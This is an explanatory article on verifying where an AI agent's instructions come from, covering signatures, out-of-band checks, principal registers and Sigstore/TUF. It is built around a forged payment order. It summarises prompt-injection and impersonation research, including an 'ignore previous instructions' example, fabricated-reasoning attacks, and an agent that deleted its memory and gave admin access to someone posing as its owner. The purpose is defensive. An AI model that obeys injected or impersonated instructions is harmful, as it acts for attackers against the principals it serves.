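# Verifying where an AI agent's instructions come from: separate channels, signatures and public logs

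## What it means to verify where an instruction came from

An AI agent is a language model, its tools and the program that runs it, and it can act without a person approving each step. Agents take their instructions as text, and anyone can write text in someone else's name. Verifying where an instruction came from means using evidence other than the message's wording to establish who issued it and how it reached the agent. Most of the methods are older than language models. They include digital signatures, public logs, telephone call-backs, and rules that require two people to make a payment. Companies built them for human clerks and conventional software. A clerk who doubts an email can ask the sender in person, but an agent may have no information about the sender beyond the text it receives.

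Suppose a company has an AI purchasing agent that reads the accounts mailbox, matches invoices to orders, keeps the supplier records and submits payments to the bank. The agent receives a message in the finance director's name with instructions to replace the bank account on file for a long-standing supplier and to pay that supplier's open invoice of 48,000 euros into the new account the same day. The supplier's name and the invoice number are correct, and the message ends with a mobile number for queries.

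Criminals have long sent messages like this to human staff, a fraud known as business email compromise. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020) describes two forms that fit the example. In one, the attacker takes over a work email account, poses as a senior person such as the chief financial officer and has a false invoice raised. In the other, the attacker breaks into a supplier's mailbox, changes the bank and contact details on genuine invoices and sends them to the customer. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) reports 305,033 incidents between October 2013 and December 2023. The FBI put losses for 2025 at $3 billion, second only to investment fraud among the crimes it listed.

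### Five questions about one message

Checking whether the finance director's message is "genuine" involves five questions that need different evidence. The company can still lose 48,000 euros if the message passes four of these checks but fails the fifth.

| Question | How the message could fail | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer: who sent it? | A stranger wrote it from a look-alike address | A signature, or confirmation over a separate channel |
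| Integrity: did anyone alter it? | The director wrote it, and someone changed the account number on the way | A signature over the whole text |
| Freshness: is it current, and meant for this agent? | It is a copy of an order the company carried out in March, or the director wrote it for a subsidiary's agent | An expiry date, a number that works only once and a named addressee, all inside the signed text |
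| Authorization: may this issuer order this action? | The director may approve payments, but only the head of procurement may change a supplier's bank details | The company's own rules, in a form that software can apply |
| Wisdom: is the action a good idea? | The director is real and entitled to give the order, but a thief in the supplier's mailbox gave her the account number | Facts about the world, such as the supplier's answer to a phone call |

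A provenance check can establish an instruction's issuer, integrity and freshness. It cannot establish authorization, though authorization depends on it, because a rule about what the finance director may order is useless until someone has established that the order is hers. It also cannot establish whether the instruction is wise. In the table's last row, an ordinary invoice fraud carried out through an honest director, a perfect provenance check may even do harm, because her valid signature makes the thief's account number more credible.

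Freshness is the easiest of these to overlook, because a copy of the March order verifies as well in December as it did on the day the director signed it. Barker (2009), in *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness*, points out that a signing time inside a signed message gives no assurance unless the accuracy of the time can be trusted. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), which issued that guidance, has since proposed to withdraw it in favour of newer timestamping standards from other bodies, but the point about dates still holds. A sequence number can be used instead of a date. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, describe a design in which every signed request to a tool carries a sequence number, and the checking software rejects any request whose number differs from the current one, so a replayed order fails.

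The same design checks permission separately from origin. The signature binds an instruction's text to its identifier, parent instruction and policy, so any later change can be detected. The system uses lists of allowed and denied resources to calculate whether the action may go ahead.

### Principals, harnesses and injected instructions

A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions the agent is meant to follow, within stated limits. The purchasing agent's principals include the finance director but not the supplier, even though the agent reads the supplier's invoices every week.

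AI developers make a similar distinction within the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, names three types of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users who talk to it. It classes documents, search results and tool outputs as "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note of them but not follow them directly.

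The finance director is a principal, but her email reaches the purchasing agent's model as the output of a mail tool, just as a stranger's would. An agent that follows this rule strictly will not act directly on her email even when she wrote it, and if it makes an exception for emails in her name, it will also act on the forger's. The company therefore needs a way for principals to send orders with proof of who sent them.

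Some unverified messages are still fairly safe to follow. Anthropic allows Claude to be less wary of unverified requests for more caution. Following an unverified request to hold all payments to the supplier might cost the company a late fee, while following one to pay into a new account might cost it 48,000 euros.

The harness is the ordinary program around the model that feeds it text and carries out its tool calls. In the example, the harness fetches the email, places it in the model's input, receives the model's request to update the supplier's account, and makes that change in the accounting system. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes the company's rules for model behaviour, says that one reason for writing explicit rules is that the model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction. The harness, by contrast, can look up which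 server delivered the email, test a signature with conventional code, and withhold a message that fails. These checks therefore belong in the harness or in a service further from the model.

Prompt injection is the reason an agent's instructions need to be verified. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines it as placing instructions in external content to make a model do something its user did not ask for. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre imagines a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model may treat the hidden text as an order. David C explains that current models enforce no security boundary between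 instructions and data inside a prompt, because they only predict what comes next in a run of text.

Injected text can also include false claims about its own authority. OpenAI reproduces a 2025 attack email, disguised as a follow-up to a staff meeting, which said that the recipient's assistant had "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles. The forged finance-director message works in the same way. The same words could be a prompt injection if a thief wrote them and a legitimate order if the director did. Rajagopalan, whose employer has its own platform for signing agent actions, and Rao argue that a model without provenance has no basis for telling the two apart. Tests in which agents misjudge who is speaking to them support their argument.

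### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash is a function that turns a message of practically any length into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. NIST calls its hash algorithms secure because nobody can feasibly find a message that matches a given digest, or two different messages with the same digest. If someone changes the account number in the director's order so that it ends in 71 instead of 17, the digest will almost certainly change, and a program can detect this by comparing the new digest with the original.

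A hash alone, though, doesn't show who issued the instruction. The hash function is public, so an attacker who changes the account number can compute a new digest and send that instead.

A public-key signature closes this gap with a pair of matching keys, as NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out. The signer keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key freely. Writing m for the message and H for the hash function, signing and checking go like this:

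1. The director's device computes the digest H(m).
2. It combines the digest with her private key to produce a signature s, and sends m and s together.
3. The harness receives a message m′, which may or may not equal m, and computes H(m′) for itself.
4. It runs a verification function on H(m′), s and the director's public key. The function accepts if s came from her private key and m′ is the message she signed.

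Only the holder of the private key can sign, but anyone can check the signature. The company can also show the result to a third party, such as a bank or a court, as evidence of who signed.

A valid signature shows only that someone used a certain private key. NIST says the security of the whole system depends on keeping private keys secret, and warns that following its standard does not guarantee that a particular implementation is secure. If malicious software on the director's laptop can use her key, it can send the harness a forged order with a valid signature.

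A valid signature does not prove who owns the key. A thief can generate a new pair of keys, sign the 48,000-euro order, and attach the public key with a note calling it the finance director's, and the signature will pass the check. A certificate addresses this with a statement, signed by someone the verifier already trusts, that a given public key belongs to a given name, usually until a given date. The company's IT department might sign one for the director that is valid until the end of the year. To check that certificate, the harness needs the IT department's own public key, and it must also establish that this key belongs to the IT department.

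The chain of verification has to end at a trust anchor, a key or authority that a verifier accepts from the start and from which other trust is derived. In the example, an administrator installs the IT department's public key when setting up the harness. No cryptography protects that first step. Anyone who can overwrite the installed key can make the agent accept someone else as the finance director, so the agent should have no permission to edit it.

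### What makes a channel out of band

Many real instructions are unsigned, and a stolen key makes a signature worthless, so companies also confirm instructions through an out-of-band channel. This is a route separate from the one the instruction arrived by. If an attacker who wrote the message and controls the account it came from needs nothing more to answer the confirmation request, the channel is in band, even if it seems separate.

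A reply in the same chat or email thread fails this test, because someone who forged an order from the finance director can also answer yes when the agent asks whether the order is real.

Calling the mobile number at the bottom of a message doesn't verify who sent it, even though the call uses a different device and a person answers. If an attacker wrote the message, they also chose the number and need only a phone to answer it. J.P. Morgan tells its business clients never to use a number from an email for a call-back, and Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* has the same rule.

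Calling the number the company already has on file for the director is a stronger check, because the attacker must take over her phone line, win her over, or have tampered with the file beforehand. All of these are still possible. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which cover people logging in to online services, restrict the use of the public telephone network for confirmation and advise checking first for warning signs such as a recent SIM change or a number moved between carriers. They also treat any change to the number on file as the enrolment of a new means of authentication, subject to the same controls. These controls matter because, if the purchasing agent may update contact details on request, an attacker can send it a new phone number on Monday and a new bank account on Thursday, and the call to confirm the account will reach the attacker.

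NIST rules out email as an out-of-band channel because a password alone may open a mailbox and others can intercept or reroute the mail. It allows both channels to end on the same device, provided the device doesn't leak information from one to the other without the person taking part. That condition was written with phones and laptops in mind, but it is also important for agents, because an agent with access to both the director's email and her text messages connects the two channels. An attacker who can steer the agent may then need only one of them.

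It also matters whom one calls. J.P. Morgan recommends calling the person who made the request, in this example the finance director, which confirms who issued the instruction. The Small Business Development Corporation, a Western Australian government body, recommends calling the supplier about changed account details. That call helps check whether following the instruction is wise, and of the two it is the one that would catch a thief who had deceived the director. Either call gives more protection if the approval covers only the exact account and sum discussed, and if the approver reads them on a screen that the agent cannot influence.

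### The steps of a full scheme

A company that wanted all of these protections would start by enrolling its principals, which means deciding who may instruct the agent and about what, and registering their public keys. The finance director would then sign each order as an instruction manifest, a structured statement of the instruction, its issuer, its addressee, its limits and its expiry. A transparency log would record the manifests so that its operator could not alter past entries without leaving proof. Independent witnesses would countersign the state of the log, so that every reader gets the same history, and monitors would check it for entries that should not be there. When the purchasing agent delegates work to another agent, it would pass on only part of its own authority. A new bank account would need confirmation over an out-of-band channel and then approval by a second authorised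 person, under a rule of two-person integrity, so that neither could make the change alone. A gateway, a service outside the agent's reach, would check each consequential action before it is carried out, without relying on the agent's account of any earlier step. The company would also have to replace lost keys, remove people who leave, and occasionally send the agent a forged order from the finance director to test whether the 48,000 euros would have been paid.

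## Why the agent cannot settle the question inside the conversation

A company could skip most of this work if its purchasing agent could read the message about the supplier's bank account and tell whether the finance director wrote it. The agent can compare the message with her earlier emails, look up the supplier's past invoices, and write back with questions. But the model receives all of this as text, and experiments published in 2026 found that models often judge text by how it sounds when they should judge it by its source.

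### How software tells a model who is speaking

A language model reads one continuous stream of text. The software around the model marks each part of that stream with a role tag, which shows what kind of source the part came from. The usual roles are system (standing instructions from whoever built the agent), user (the user's requests), assistant (the model's replies), reasoning (the model's working notes) and tool (anything a tool returns). In the example, a rule such as "pay only approved suppliers" would carry the system tag, and the email in the finance director's name would carry the tool tag.

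AI companies train their models to give some sources more authority than others. OpenAI calls its ranking the chain of command. Every policy in its Model Spec and every instruction the model receives has an authority level, and when two of them conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. Neither developers nor users can override the hard rules at the top. Defaults apply unless someone asks for something else. If a user asks for a roast, the model should generally provide one, despite a lower-ranking policy against abuse, but if a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should refuse. OpenAI describes the chain of command as a target for its models' behaviour and says that training can never cover every situation.

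A ranking of instructions is useful only if each one is labeled with its correct source. The ranking places a user's instruction above a sentence in a fetched document, but it doesn't show which of the two the model is reading. If the model treats the forged email as a user's instruction, it can apply the ranking perfectly and still send the thief money.

The software may attach the wrong label, for example by pasting an email into the user's part of the stream. This is an ordinary programming error that the company can find and fix. The model may also rely on something other than the label, even when the label is correct. A correct label that the model respects still has limited value here, because it identifies a kind of source rather than a particular person.

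### Role confusion

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text, whatever its tag. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate a property of each token (a word or part of a word) from the numbers the model computes for it. To train the probe, they wrapped the same neutral passages of web text in each of the five tags and had it predict the tag. Since the words were the same under every tag, the probe could learn only from the tag's effect on the model. In ordinary conversations, text with the user tag also tends to sound like a user, so a probe trained on them might have learned the style instead of the tag. For each token, the probe gives a probability for every role. The researchers call the probability of the user role "Userness" and that of the tool role "Toolness".

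The researchers then ran the probes on real conversations. In one, about gardening, the tags made almost no difference to how the model's working notes scored for the reasoning role. The score was 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags.

A larger test, with 200 conversations and four models, more closely resembles the forged email. The researchers put text written by users under the tool tag. If the models had relied on the tag, Userness would have dropped to around zero, but it stayed between 76% and 88%, and Toolness never rose above 20%.

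Ye and colleagues call this role confusion, meaning that text that imitates a role gains that role's authority. Style is the main cue, but text can also gain authority by stating its role. The researchers put the same command into web pages with 212 different framings, some of which declared that the text came from the user. Those made up 24% of the framings and all of the top 5% by Userness. A forged email that opens by naming the finance director as its sender makes the same kind of claim.

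The probe scores also predicted what agents did. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the success rate was 2% in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. This is a correlation, and some framings may have been more persuasive for other reasons. Another experiment in the paper gives better evidence of cause. The researchers added fabricated reasoning, written in the target model's own style, to harmful requests, and 61% of the attacks succeeded. Rewording the same arguments to remove that style cut the success rate to 10%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones.

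Ye and colleagues ran their probes on four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters and left larger models to future work. They could test the fabricated reasoning on more models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family, where it also worked in 17% to 52% of cases.

The same probes suggest a problem with writing the rules into the agent's standing instructions. The later a passage came in the stream, the less strongly the model represented it as system text, and adding more system tags did not help. A rule against acting on emailed payment orders may therefore have less effect at the end of a long list of instructions than at the beginning.

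Developers can train a model to recognise known attacks, but Ye and colleagues argue that this has a drawback. A model that can't tell who sent a request has to treat the request itself as suspicious, whoever sent it. An agent trained to treat changes of bank details this way would also be suspicious of the real ones, and the model, rather than the company, would decide whom to obey.

### A test the model writes and grades itself

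A human clerk who doubts a sender might ask a few questions. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) tested this approach with ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2. A user claimed to be one of the model's developers, and all five models declined to take the user's word for it. The user then asked the model to write questions that only a real developer could answer, and to judge the answers. The researchers prepared those answers from public documentation and general engineering knowledge, and supplied no credentials.

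Claude refused to set the test because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT asked questions but said that good answers would show knowledge, not identity, and returned "Cannot Verify". Qwen and Mistral returned "Verified", and Qwen welcomed the user back and offered help with the code. Llama also accepted the user as its developer. It then described details of its own deployment that it claimed to see directly, but some of them did not match the computer it was running on.

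The three models that accepted the claim each wrote the questions, decided what counted as a good answer, and graded the answers. Some questions asked for information that was not public, so the model had nothing to check the answers against. Harder questions would not have helped, because the sender could get the answers from a leaked document, a colleague or another model, and a correct answer does not prove who sent it. If the purchasing agent asks the sender for the supplier's last three invoice numbers, a correct answer shows only that the sender has seen the invoices, which a thief who has broken into the supplier's mailbox could also have done.

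The researchers asked Qwen and Mistral whether the verdict changed what the user could do, and both answered that it gave no new access or tool permissions. This is mildly reassuring, but these are self-reports, and the study did not give the models tools to misuse. Abbas and Xu worry more about software that saves the verdict. A note in the agent's memory that reads "sender: finance director, status: verified" may look like an established fact a week later, when the conversation that produced it is gone. They propose that text from a user or a model should never be able to create or change an identity record. The record would include the role, who vouched for it, how strong the evidence was and when it expires.

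The study is small. It used one false identity and one basic script, and it reports one outcome per model rather than a success rate over repeated runs. The answers varied because each model wrote its own questions, and Llama had a longer conversation than the others. The results show that some assistants in use in 2026 can fail in this way, but not how often, and they are too limited to rank the models.

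### Display names, stable identifiers and lost memory

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, file storage, a command line and access to the chat service Discord, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Each agent had an owner with authority over it.

A researcher who was not the agent's owner changed their Discord display name to the owner's. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account's user ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent had no access there to the earlier exchange or its own suspicions, and it accepted the researcher as its owner. On the researcher's orders, it deleted the files that held its memory and settings and handed over administrative access.

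A Discord user can choose any display name, but their user ID stays constant. The agent had checked the ID in one channel but relied on the display name in the other, where it had nothing to compare the ID with. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID into the agent's standing instructions so that it is available in every channel. They add that this is harder for an agent that works across several services, which may not offer a stable identifier.

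These agents could edit their own instruction files, so an attacker who fooled one of them once could have had it replace the ID. The purchasing agent's list of principals and their account identifiers should therefore be stored where the agent can read it but not change it. A record of refused requests should be kept there too. Otherwise, a forger whom the agent refuses one day can start afresh the next.

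A stable identifier still establishes only which account sent a message. In another test, a researcher emailed two agents from his own address, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and Discord accounts. Both agents refused to believe him, which was correct. But they then asked the owner's Discord account whether it was still the owner's, and treated the answer "I am still me, your creator" as proof. An impostor in control of the account would have given the same answer. Each agent also took comfort from the other's agreement, although both were relying on the same account. (Agents that work together can mislead each other about identity in other ways as well.)

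The agents were right by luck, in a sense. If the owner had really lost his accounts, the agents would have kept obeying the thief, and the owner would have had no way to regain control of them. One agent rejected the other proofs the researcher offered because he controlled them. That reasoning was sound, but the agent had no independent way to check his claim.

These are individual cases from a deliberately permissive set-up, so they don't show how often impersonation succeeds. Several people had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before someone thought of opening a new channel.

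### How far better training helps

These cases can be read more optimistically. Two of the five assistants in Abbas and Xu's study handled the false developer correctly, and better training might get the others to do the same. In the Discord experiment, one researcher tried fake system broadcasts, fake configuration settings and fake administrator tags, and the agent refused across more than 14 variations, replying that "fake authority tags don't grant authority."

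Figures from late 2026 partly support this view. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that a standard set of injected instructions, not adapted to the target, succeeded in 4.1% of scenarios against Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 and 10.4% against the open model Qwen3.6-35B. An earlier test in a different set-up found a 30.7% success rate against the older GPT-4o-mini. *AutoPI* did not cover the strongest models, such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because of the cost.

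Attack success rates rise when tests use stronger attacks. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares attacks that aim at a fixed target with attacks that aim at a wrong result close to the agent's real task. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) starts with fixed injected text, then lets an attacker revise it in response to the agent, with up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks.

| Test | Model | Standard attack succeeds | Harder attack succeeds | What makes it harder |
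|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On Task, Off Track* | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 13.7% | Wrong result close to the real task |
| *On Task, Off Track* | Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | Wrong result close to the real task |
| *BrowseSafe++* | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | Attacker adapts to the agent |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | Attacker adapts to the agent |

In both tests, attacks succeeded less often in some cases that matter to a company worried about payments. In *On Task, Off Track*, the rates were 2.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.4% for Claude Opus 5 when the result close to the task was harmful and not merely wrong. It isn't clear whether a new account number on a real invoice would count as harmful or merely wrong, since it does serious harm but looks like a routine correction. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks that had to change something in an application, as a payment does, succeeded less often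 than attacks on the agent's answers. The adaptive attacker still succeeded in 7.9% of such cases against Sonnet 5 and 28.5% against GPT-5.5. Overall, the other five models in that test fell to between 79% and 95% of adaptive attacks.

A low attack success rate covers only the attacks that were tested, and a real attacker can use others. *RAISED* (2026) presents a method for training models to resist injected instructions. An automated search for adaptive attacks on its models made no progress, but the paper does not count this as a sign of robustness because the search received no signal it could learn from. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) suggests that even stronger models may remain vulnerable to increasingly sophisticated attacks.

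Attackers can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the standard attack's success rate rose from 0.8% on the first attempt to 2.3% within three, almost exactly as the formula predicts. At 0.8% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 messages succeeds would be 55%. The real figure may well be lower, because a message that fails three times may fail every time. Claude Opus 5's rate rose more slowly than the formula predicts, from 0.7% to 1.5%. Even so, another email costs the thief almost nothing, and the company loses 48,000 euros if one succeeds.

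Even a perfectly trained model cannot distinguish a real order from a perfect copy. Let x be everything the model can read when it decides whether to carry out an order, and let a(x) be the probability that it does. If the director and a thief each send a message that leaves the model with the same x, then a(x) is the same for both. A model that carries out 95% of the director's orders will therefore carry out 95% of perfect copies. Training can raise or lower a(x), but only for both senders at once. The thief does have to insert his own account number, but a new account number usually gives the model little indication of whose it is.

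Context often helps, because most forgeries are imperfect and a careful agent will notice an odd phrase or an unusual deadline. But the agent can tell the director from a thief who makes no mistakes only if it has a fact that the thief cannot write into the message.

### Why "signature valid" is not enough

The harness can supply such a fact by checking the director's signature. The obvious way to pass on the result is to add a line above her email that reads "signature valid", to indicate that the model can proceed.

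A thief can write the same line at the top of his own email. To tell the two apart, the model would have to determine whether the harness or the sender wrote the line, which is the original problem again. The company could add a second line to authenticate the first, but a thief can copy that too, and any further line would have the same weakness.

A secret word shared by the harness and the model would stop an attacker for a while. But the model has to read the word to recognise it, so it may also repeat it in a reply, and anyone who sees that reply can then use it. Reserved markers are better because the harness can remove anything resembling its own marker from incoming text. Only the harness can then write the real marker, so the marker reliably shows where text came from. It is less certain that the model will act on it, since the models Ye and colleagues probed followed the style of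 text over its genuine tags.

The regress ends when the result no longer has to pass through the model. The harness can keep its own record of which messages carried a valid signature, and from whom, where no email or model output can alter it. When the model asks to change the supplier's bank account, the harness looks up the order in that record and blocks the change if it finds no valid signature. It also compares the account number and amount with those in the signed text, because a model that has been fooled might otherwise cite a genuine order to support a false payment. A forged "signature valid" line may still mislead the model, but it can't change the record. Abbas and Xu also conclude that software should determine permission from the trusted identity, the policy and the action, and never from the model's assessment of who is speaking. If a company doesn't trust the harness either,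 it can move this check to a separate service outside the agent.

A conventional program must also check the signature. The program gives the same exact answer for a given signature, message and key, whatever else the email contains. A model bases its answer on all the text it is given, including any claim that the IT department has already checked the signature. A capable model might do the arithmetic correctly, but its statement that it did so would not be proof.

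Giving the model a tool for checking signatures solves only part of this, because the model still chooses which message, signature and key to submit, and reports the result. It might submit a public key that the thief enclosed with his email. The harness should therefore run the check on the email exactly as it arrived, before the model reads it, and take the director's public key from its own records.

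## Deciding who may instruct the agent and enrolling their keys

Before the harness can check the finance director's signature against its own records, someone must decide who belongs in those records. Managers decide who may give the agent which instructions. Tying a key to each of those people is security work. A thief who gets his own key enrolled under the director's name can sign instructions as the director without forging a signature.

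### The register of principals

The company writes its decisions into a register, a short file that the harness consults before every action. For the purchasing agent it might look like this:

| Principal | Stable identifier | May order | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director | Employee 1042 | Payment of an invoice | Up to 50,000 euros, and only to an account already on file |
| Head of procurement | Employee 0871 | A change to a supplier's bank details | Only after a call to the supplier and a second approval |
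| Accounts clerk | Employee 1310 | A hold on any payment | Cannot lift a hold |
| Ordering system | Service account orders-01 | A new purchase order | Approved suppliers only, up to 5,000 euros |

Anyone missing from the register can order nothing.

The message in the director's name asks for a payment and a change of bank details, and the harness looks up each request separately. Even if the signature is valid, the harness refuses both. The 48,000 euros are within her limit, but the money would go to an account that is not on file. She also has no entry for changing bank details. A thief who had stolen her key would get the same refusals, and to succeed would also have to deceive or rob the head of procurement.

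If the register stores the limits for each job separately from each person's key, a new finance director gets the previous director's limits and a new key, and nobody has to hand a key on.

An employee number is a better identifier than an email address, because an address can pass to someone else. Whoever takes over a shared address such as "finance.director" gets everything the register grants to it, and so does anyone who buys the company's domain after it lapses. PyPI (2025), the main public store of Python packages, now checks regularly for expired domains to prevent this kind of takeover.

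An identifier can also be too specific. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested a rule that raises an alert when the identity on a software package's signature changes from one release to the next. The rule flagged 75.8% of the packages with at least two such signatures, largely because the identity included the name of the code branch or version tag. Without that part, the figure fell to 13.9%. Similarly, if a company registered the director's laptop as part of her identity, her identity would change each time she got a new one.

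### Long-lived keys, passkeys and short-lived certificates

With a long-lived key, the director generates a key pair once, the company enters the public key in the register, and she signs with the private key for years. This needs no outside service. But she has to keep the private key secret for all that time, and she may never notice if someone copies the key file. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites many studies in which people struggled with tools of this type.

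A passkey is a key pair that a phone, laptop or hardware security key creates for one website. The owner usually unlocks it with a PIN, a fingerprint or their face. At login, the site sends a random string, called a challenge, and the device signs it. *Using WebAuthn for Signing*, by the security-key maker Yubico, explains how to sign a document the same way, with the document's hash as the challenge. The device signs a bundle containing the hash and data from the browser and the device, so the company must keep the whole bundle to check the signature later.

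This method is risky if the director uses one passkey both to log in and to sign orders. A hash looks like a random string, so an attacker who controls the login server could send her the hash of a forged order, and she would sign it thinking she was logging in. Using a separate passkey, on a site that only signs orders, prevents this. A proposed extension to the passkey standard would create a dedicated signing key, which Lundberg's *Add "sign" extension* describes as associated with the login key but different from it. Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* offers an early version but warns against using it in production. According to Delitz's *Passkey Signing* (2026), no stable browser supported the extension in September 2026.

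Some passkeys stay on one device, while others sync between devices through a cloud account. NIST accepts synced passkeys at the middle of its three assurance levels, as the passkey vendor Corbado notes. A key that never leaves its device is safer for people who can order payments, because a thief who takes over a cloud account may also get the keys synced through it.

Sigstore, a signing service built for open-source software, uses a new key for each signature, so signers don't need a long-lived one. A short-lived certificate ties each key to an account the signer already has.

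| | Long-lived key | Passkey on one device | Sigstore certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the private key is | In a file or device, for years | Inside the device | In memory, for one signing |
| What the register holds | The public key | The public key | The account and its login provider |
| What a thief needs | A copy of the key | The device and its PIN | The director's login, or control of the provider |
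| How the company ends it | Removes the key from the register | Removes the key from the register | Removes the entry and closes the account |

None of the three fully protects the director against malicious software on her laptop.

### How Sigstore signs an order

Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* describes how Fulcio, the project's certificate authority, issues a certificate. For the director's order, the whole process would run like this:

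1. The director logs in with an identity provider, a service such as Google or Microsoft that already handles her logins. The provider returns a token, a signed statement that names her account and has an expiry time.
2. The signing program on her laptop creates a new key pair in memory.
3. The program sends Fulcio the token, the public key, and her account identifier signed with the private key. That last item proves that the program holds the private key.
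4. Fulcio fetches the provider's public keys and checks the token with them. It then checks the signed identifier.
5. Fulcio issues a short-lived certificate that links the public key to her account and names the provider. It also enters the certificate in a public log.
6. The program signs the order and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's log of signatures, which records the time.
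7. The program discards the private key.

The harness then checks that the signature matches the certificate, that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the recorded time falls within the certificate's short validity period, and that the account and provider both match the register. It checks the provider as well as the account name because a different provider might vouch for someone else under the same email address.

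This design avoids revocation, which means telling every verifier that a key is no longer good, because the key is already gone and the certificate soon expires. The director's login is now the secret that needs protecting. Fulcio accepts a valid token from a trusted provider as sufficient proof of identity, so anyone who can log in as her can get a real certificate in her name. Anyone at the provider who can issue tokens could do the same, as could any company administrator who can reset her login.

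Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that a compromised account or provider could lead Fulcio to issue unauthorised certificates, and relies on the public log to make them detectable. Fulcio does not monitor that log, so the account's owner has to. If she finds an unauthorised certificate the next morning, the 48,000 euros may already be gone.

Kalu and colleagues interviewed 17 security practitioners, recruited through the researchers' own networks, about using Sigstore. They reported that identity-based signing had eased the old problems with keys, but that difficulties with integration, privacy and their own organisations still held back adoption. Privacy would matter to the purchasing company because the public log would show who signs for it and when. To avoid this, the company could run its own copy of Fulcio.

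Passkeys on hardware devices seem the better choice for the few people who can order payments, because someone must touch the device for each signature. The ordering system runs without a person to do this, so short-lived certificates suit it. It can get them from Fulcio by proving its identity with its own token.

### How the harness gets and replaces its trust anchors

Whichever method the company picks, the harness needs a trust anchor, either Fulcio's root certificate or the key that signs the register. Replacing an anchor is harder than installing the first one, because an attacker could send the harness a fake replacement. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for secure software updates, solves this problem, and Sigstore uses it to distribute its own root certificate and log key.

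TUF starts from a root file, which lists the keys that the harness should trust for each task, the number of signatures each task requires (the threshold), a version number and an expiry date. Keyholders sign the root file with keys they keep offline. If the threshold is k out of n keys, a thief needs k keys to forge a root file, and the company can lose n − k keys and still sign a new one. With a threshold of three out of five, the company can withstand two thefts or two losses. *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (Lorenc, 2021) names the first five keyholders for Sigstore's own root, who came from Red Hat, Google, New York University and Purdue University.

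To change the root keys, the keyholders publish a new version of the file with enough signatures from both the old keys and the new. In TUF's example, version 1 has a threshold of two signatures and version 2 a threshold of three, so version 2 needs at least two signatures from keys listed in version 1 and three from keys listed in version 2. A harness that has been offline for a year downloads every version it missed and checks them in order, so it can follow the chain from the anchor it already has.

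A thief who steals enough root keys to meet the threshold can follow the same procedure. The company would then have to install a new anchor by hand, and TUF advises it to assume that the attackers have already taken over the affected machines.

The company can distribute the register the same way. The root file names the keys that may sign the register, and the harness rejects any version older than the one it has. An attacker who cannot forge a register might still block delivery of the new one, so the harness keeps accepting orders from someone the company dismissed last week. This is a freeze attack in TUF's terminology. To limit it, an automated process in TUF regularly signs a short-lived statement of which version is current. If that statement lasts 24 hours, the harness stops accepting orders within a day of the attacker blocking updates. Only the statement needs frequent signing,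 so the keys that sign the register can stay offline.

### Enrolling a principal for the first time

No earlier key can vouch for a principal's first one, so the company has to rely on people and paperwork. For the finance director it could proceed as follows:

1. The personnel department confirms that she holds the job, and someone other than the director approves her limits.
2. She comes in person to a colleague who checks her identity, and brings two security keys, one of them a spare.
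3. She registers both keys on the signing site. If this involves a second computer, the site links it with a one-time code that she types in herself. NIST allows such codes to last ten minutes at most and forbids sending them by email.
4. She signs a harmless test order with each key, and the harness checks both signatures.
5. The keyholders sign a new register with her entry.
6. The company notifies her at two addresses that it had on file before the enrolment began.

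Meeting in person also avoids a gap in NIST's rules for adding a key to an existing account. The owner must log in at the assurance level she will use the new key for, or at the highest level the account already supports if that is lower. If the account has only a password, a thief who knows it can therefore add his own hardware key. NIST requires a notice to the owner through an independent channel, which helps if she reads it before the thief uses the key.

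### Recovering from a lost device

Recovery requests are routine, which makes a false one hard to spot. PyPI resolved 2,221 requests to recover individual accounts in 2025. NIST advises treating any lost device as stolen, so the company should suspend the lost key as soon as the director reports it.

If she still has her spare, she signs in with it and uses it to authorise a replacement. If she has lost both, she goes through the in-person enrolment again. NIST also permits weaker routes, including codes printed at enrolment, sent to an address on file or sent to a trusted contact. A code sent to an address can be as short as six digits. If the company accepted a code sent by text message, a thief could get around the hardware keys by taking over her phone number.

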